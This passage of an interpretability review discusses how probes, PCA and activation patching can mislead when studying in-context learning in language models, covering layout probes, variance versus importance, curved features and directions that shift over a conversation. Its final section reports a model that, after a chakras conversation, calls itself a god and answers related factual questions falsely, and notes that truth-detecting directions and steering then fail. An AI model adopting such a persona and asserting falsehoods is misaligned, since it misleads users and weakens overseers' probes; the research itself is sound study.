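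The shift also can't explain why the zero-shot probe did worse on activations from prompts with demonstrations. The probe uses only differences between words, and adding the same vector to every word leaves these differences unchanged. Something else must have changed, such as the directions that distinguish one word from another. Matsutani and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they base their interpretation on the probe scores and the overlap of the planes as well as the angle.

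Prompt length could account for some of the shift, as it seemed to in Ovcharov's tests with random text. With 16 demonstrations, the final walk comes after many hundreds of words, while the zero-shot walk comes near the start of the prompt. A fairer comparison would put unrelated text, or demonstrations with wrong answers, before the final walk. When Matsutani and colleagues replaced the answers in the demonstrations' word pairs with random words, accuracy fell substantially. If the shot vector looked much the same with these random answers, it would have little to do with the improvement in accuracy.

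### Removing the layout

The main evidence that demonstrations make the model use the layout comes from removing it. In the final walk only, Matsutani and colleagues set the part of each word's activation inside the probe's plane to the average over all the words, at every layer. They then trained a new probe, removed its plane as well, and continued for 20 rounds.

For comparison, they changed the activations along random directions at right angles to the layout. They used the same number of directions and made each word's change as large as in the real removal. The table shows how much the two interventions lowered the probability of the correct answer on the 4 by 4 grid, converted from the average changes in log-probability:

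| Model | Layout removed, zero-shot | Random change, zero-shot | Layout removed, 16 demonstrations | Random change, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 10% | 3% | 4% |

Matsutani and colleagues focus on how much more harm removing the layout did than the random change. This extra harm was greater with demonstrations than without them in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations lead the model to use the layout more, though still only partially.

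But most of this increase comes from the control. Between no demonstrations and 16, the harm from the random change fell in all 15 cases, while the harm from removing the layout rose in eight and fell in seven. For Qwen3-4B in the table, demonstrations cut the harm from the random change to a quarter but barely changed the harm from removing the layout. When Matsutani and colleagues measure harm as a relative fall in probability, they report a general tendency for removing the layout to do more harm as demonstrations are added, but the log-probabilities show no consistent increase.

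The results may mean that demonstrations make the model more resistant to disturbance in general, while its dependence on the layout stays about the same. Even then, the layout would still matter more than an arbitrary direction in at least some cases once demonstrations are present. With 16 demonstrations, removing the layout did more harm than the random change in nine of the 15 cases, compared with only one without demonstrations.

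The removal was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe on the smallest model still scored 0.70 at layer 20 without demonstrations and 0.68 with 16, down from 0.78 and 0.76. The model could still have used what was left, so the modest harm may understate how much the layout matters.

A more basic limitation is that the plane may contain information other than the layout. Matsutani and colleagues state that their control accounts for removing random directions but not for removing other information relevant to the task. A random direction probably carries little that the model needs, whereas the layout's plane may also help to identify the words themselves, as it would if neighbour mixing produced the layout. Removing the plane would then make the model worse at copying transitions and at working out which words remain, even if it never used the graph as a whole.

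A better control would be a plane that helps to tell the words apart but contains no information about the graph. A researcher could get one by training the same probe on a graph with the words in the wrong places. Moving words within the layout would be even more informative. If a model has learned "two steps to the right", changing the question word's position should change the answer to the word two steps to the right of the new position. This change is harder to produce by accident than a fall in accuracy, and a model could not produce it just by copying a single transition from the walk.

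## What a low-dimensional summary leaves out

A projection can predict the model's behavior poorly even if it replicates on new prompts and passes every control for length and wording. Explained variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, but a small difference may affect the model's output much more than a large one.

### Variance and importance

Suppose that activations have two independent coordinates. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the subject of the question, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the task that the examples demonstrate. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the first component explains 99% of the total variance. The model uses only the task coordinate to choose between two answers. If the researcher kept only the first component, the model would lose the task information and be right half the time.

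Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar mismatch in small networks trained to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, *Representation biases*, 2025). A plot of the first two components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with no clear sign of the hard one.

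The network used both features. Adding or subtracting the average difference between activations with and without a feature could flip the network's answer for that feature on every input, without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change, so its low variance meant that the network separated the two answers by a shorter distance, not that it relied on the feature less.

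Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature first, and its variance kept growing long after they had mastered it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The bias also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These intermediate steps leave different patterns in the activations, and measuring only the final feature misses some of them. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

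Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones, but much of this may follow from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a share p of inputs and always moves the activation by the same vector, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time. The rare feature would therefore account for 36% as much variance as the common one even if the network represented both in the same way.

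The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. In some image networks, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. No standard correction is therefore possible. The networks were also small and the tasks artificial, so the figures don't apply to language models. Still, the format and subject of a prompt are probably easier to compute than the relation its examples share. If language models have a similar bias, the first components would tend to reflect format and subject even when the relation determines the answer.

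One could reasonably reply that the leading components did show something the network computed. Lampinen and colleagues agree that researchers can still learn much from such analyses, but they object to treating the result as complete.

### Ranking directions by their effect

One remedy is to rank directions by how much they affect the output. If the model's score for an answer is w · h, then a component with direction vₖ and variance λₖ contributes

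(w · vₖ)² λₖ

to the variance of that score. In the two-coordinate example, a score equal to the second coordinate has w = (0, 1), so the components contribute 0 and 1. If the subject also had a slight effect, with w = (0.05, 1), they would contribute 0.25 and 1. The component with 1% of the variance in the activations would then account for 80% of the variance in the score.

The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the researcher would replace w with the gradient, which is the slope of the score at a given activation. This requires choosing an output in advance and computing a gradient for every prompt. The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes to the activation, and the model may respond differently to a large one.

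Distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace until patching it gives the desired answers, deals with large changes directly. However, the patch may work through a pathway the model normally doesn't use, and the researcher must already have a hypothesis about what each patch should do. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the method to study questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained separate subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, and repeated this after each attention and MLP step. They tried subspaces of different sizes, up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays. The largest usually worked best, so the chosen size may reflect the limit they set more than the number of dimensions the model needs.

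### Simplified models on new inputs

Keeping only a few components amounts to replacing the model with a simpler one. The simpler model may make the same predictions only on familiar inputs, so agreement on those inputs doesn't show that the summary contains everything that matters.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, using 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. They did this almost perfectly for bracket arrangements not in the training data, and with about 75% accuracy for sequences with deeper nesting.

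The researchers then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the opening bracket that the model has to match. They kept only the leading directions of its queries and keys, computed from 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect, the two often disagreed. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in some cases where the original succeeded.

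For example, suppose that a summary records only whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. In "( { }", the open bracket is at depth 1 and the closed one is at depth 2, so the summary distinguishes them. In "( { [ ] }", there is also a closed bracket at depth 3, which is odd like depth 1, so the summary gives the square bracket and the round one the same value. The summary would work perfectly on shallow sequences and fail on deeper ones. Friedman and colleagues found a component that encoded odd and even depths, and they suggest that the simplified models kept such coarse features but lost finer distinctions.

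A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another test, the researchers made the second layer give all its attention to the position with the highest score. The simplified model closely matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

In a repeat of the tests, larger transformers learned to predict the next character of computer code from Java functions. The simplified versions matched these models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was widest for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention head left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java but 61% in another language.

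That head behaved like an induction head, which makes the result especially relevant to in-context learning. But the simplified head was a poor approximation from the start, since it changed a quarter of the predictions in Java. The bracket experiment is better evidence that a summary can look nearly perfect and then fail on new inputs. Both experiments simplified one component at a time in small models, and neither shows how large the gap would be in a current language model.

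Including the new inputs when computing the directions should help if the familiar inputs don't vary in the way that matters. For example, no training sequence in the bracket experiment went deeper than 10 levels, so the researchers expected that adding deeper ones would improve some of the simplified models. But this requires knowing which new inputs to include, and the explanation is often meant to predict what will happen on inputs nobody has tried.

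Refitting may not help if the model uses a feature that has little variance on the new inputs too. Lampinen and colleagues kept only the leading components in the networks that learned an easy and a hard task, then measured accuracy again. With two components, the network was still perfect on the easy task, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Removing the leading components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy task. Keeping more components would solve the problem in this case, but it would make the summary less simple. It is therefore worth comparing the simplified and original models on difficult inputs as well as on a random sample of ordinary ones.

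### Curved structure

Some concepts don't fit along a single direction. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle of radius 1, projecting them onto the line through Monday and the centre gives Monday a coordinate of 1. Tuesday and Sunday both get 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Telling the days in each pair apart requires a second direction.

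*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines features that need several dimensions. A feature is reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of the first, and separate features for different breeds of dog an example of the second. A circle is not reducible, because its two coordinates are dependent (knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other) and both are active for most points on the circle.

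PCA can show a circle if the researcher plots the right pair of components. In the activations that Engels and colleagues examined, the circle usually appeared in the second and third, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active. Sparse autoencoders can obscure the circle because they use as few directions as possible for each activation. This favors learning many directions around the circle, perhaps one per day of the week, over combining two for every day. Someone who inspected these directions one at a time would see separate days but not their order.

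Engels and colleagues' remedy is to put the pieces back together:

1. Group the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each activation using only the directions in one group.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations, and look for shapes that don't split into simpler parts.

Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2's activations that represent days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Their automatic test ranked the three corresponding groups of autoencoder features 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. The method needs a trained autoencoder and a search through many groups, and its test handles only two dimensions at a time. They found few other features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

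They also tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving around the circle. The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

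The best evidence comes from patching between different kinds of question. Patching the trained subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Patching from questions about months into sums gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 did most of the addition, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

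The two studies are compatible. The model may use the circle at "August" to identify which month the question names, while the later calculation treats that month as a number. Feucht and colleagues studied one model, using only addition questions, and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

### The space between the points

If we draw a smooth curve through a few averages, the points between them may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" moved it slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that positions between two days might represent the time of day.

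Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", with different hours filled in, the first component mostly encoded the hour, and the circle of days lay in the second and third. Changing the hour moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

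In one experiment, the model had to predict an hour from prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation at "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane of the circle of weekdays, along the direction that separated "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours. The plot of the circle therefore left out most of the information about time that affected the prediction.

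Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states instead of a continuous scale. This is weaker evidence than the tests with hours, because low sensitivity may not mark the places that a model normally uses, and part of the pattern came from the scores for the day names. Weekdays are also discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might behave differently.

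The same measurements show a weakness in ranking directions by gradient. Slight movements from an ordinary "Monday" activation barely change the model's output, so the gradient there is small. But moving all the way to "Tuesday" changes the output a great deal, so the gradient would understate how much the position on the circle matters. Moving the activation by realistic amounts avoids this problem but requires many more runs of the model.

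### Directions that change with context

The preceding text can shift activations without changing how they are arranged relative to one another. Gupta and colleagues collected web excerpts that ended in the name of a day, and found that activations for the same day were widely scattered. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for every day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The typical scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the radius of the circle that the days form. Most of the scatter had come from the text shifting the whole circle. Subtracting the average removes this shift, but it requires several matched versions of every prompt.

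Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more serious change in the chat model Gemma 3 27B. They appended each possible answer in turn to yes-or-no questions and fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They tracked the change using a margin, which is the factual answer's score minus the other answer's score, summed over the questions. A shift common to both answers cancels out, so it can't explain a negative margin.

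The first test used a short prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, even for general questions about science. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction reflected which answer was appropriate, not which was true. They therefore fitted a new direction to questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it would stay consistent when the prompt reversed the model's answers.

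They then placed one of two conversations before the questions. In the first, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the second, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions related to the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
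|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The percentages are the share of questions the model answered correctly. A claim to be conscious counts as incorrect, which is debatable, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

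Replaying a script from elsewhere had much the same effect as a conversation the model wrote itself. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to take part. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, which fits these results better than a lasting change in what it knows. If so, the direction may have a fairly stable meaning, such as "what this character would call true", and "factual" was the wrong label for it.

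Steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction, was also unreliable. The researchers fitted another direction to activations at the token just before the answer. With no earlier text, pushing along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "no", but after the consciousness conversation, it worked as expected. An intervention that works in one long context may therefore fail in another.

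The evidence covers only a few conversations. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter version. The main measurements were taken after the answer, so they do not show that the direction influenced it. The steering test does not show this either, because it used a different direction at a different position.

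These results suggest that a direction fitted to zero-shot prompts may not have the same meaning after many in-context examples. Fitting it to several kinds of prompt is sensible, but adding the opposite-day prompts did not prevent the later reversals. Refitting in the new context is more direct, but it requires questions with known answers on the topic that the context is likely to affect. General questions would not have been enough here, because they still gave the expected result in both conversations. A researcher who wants to use the direction to detect false statements would need to know which statements are false before refitting it.
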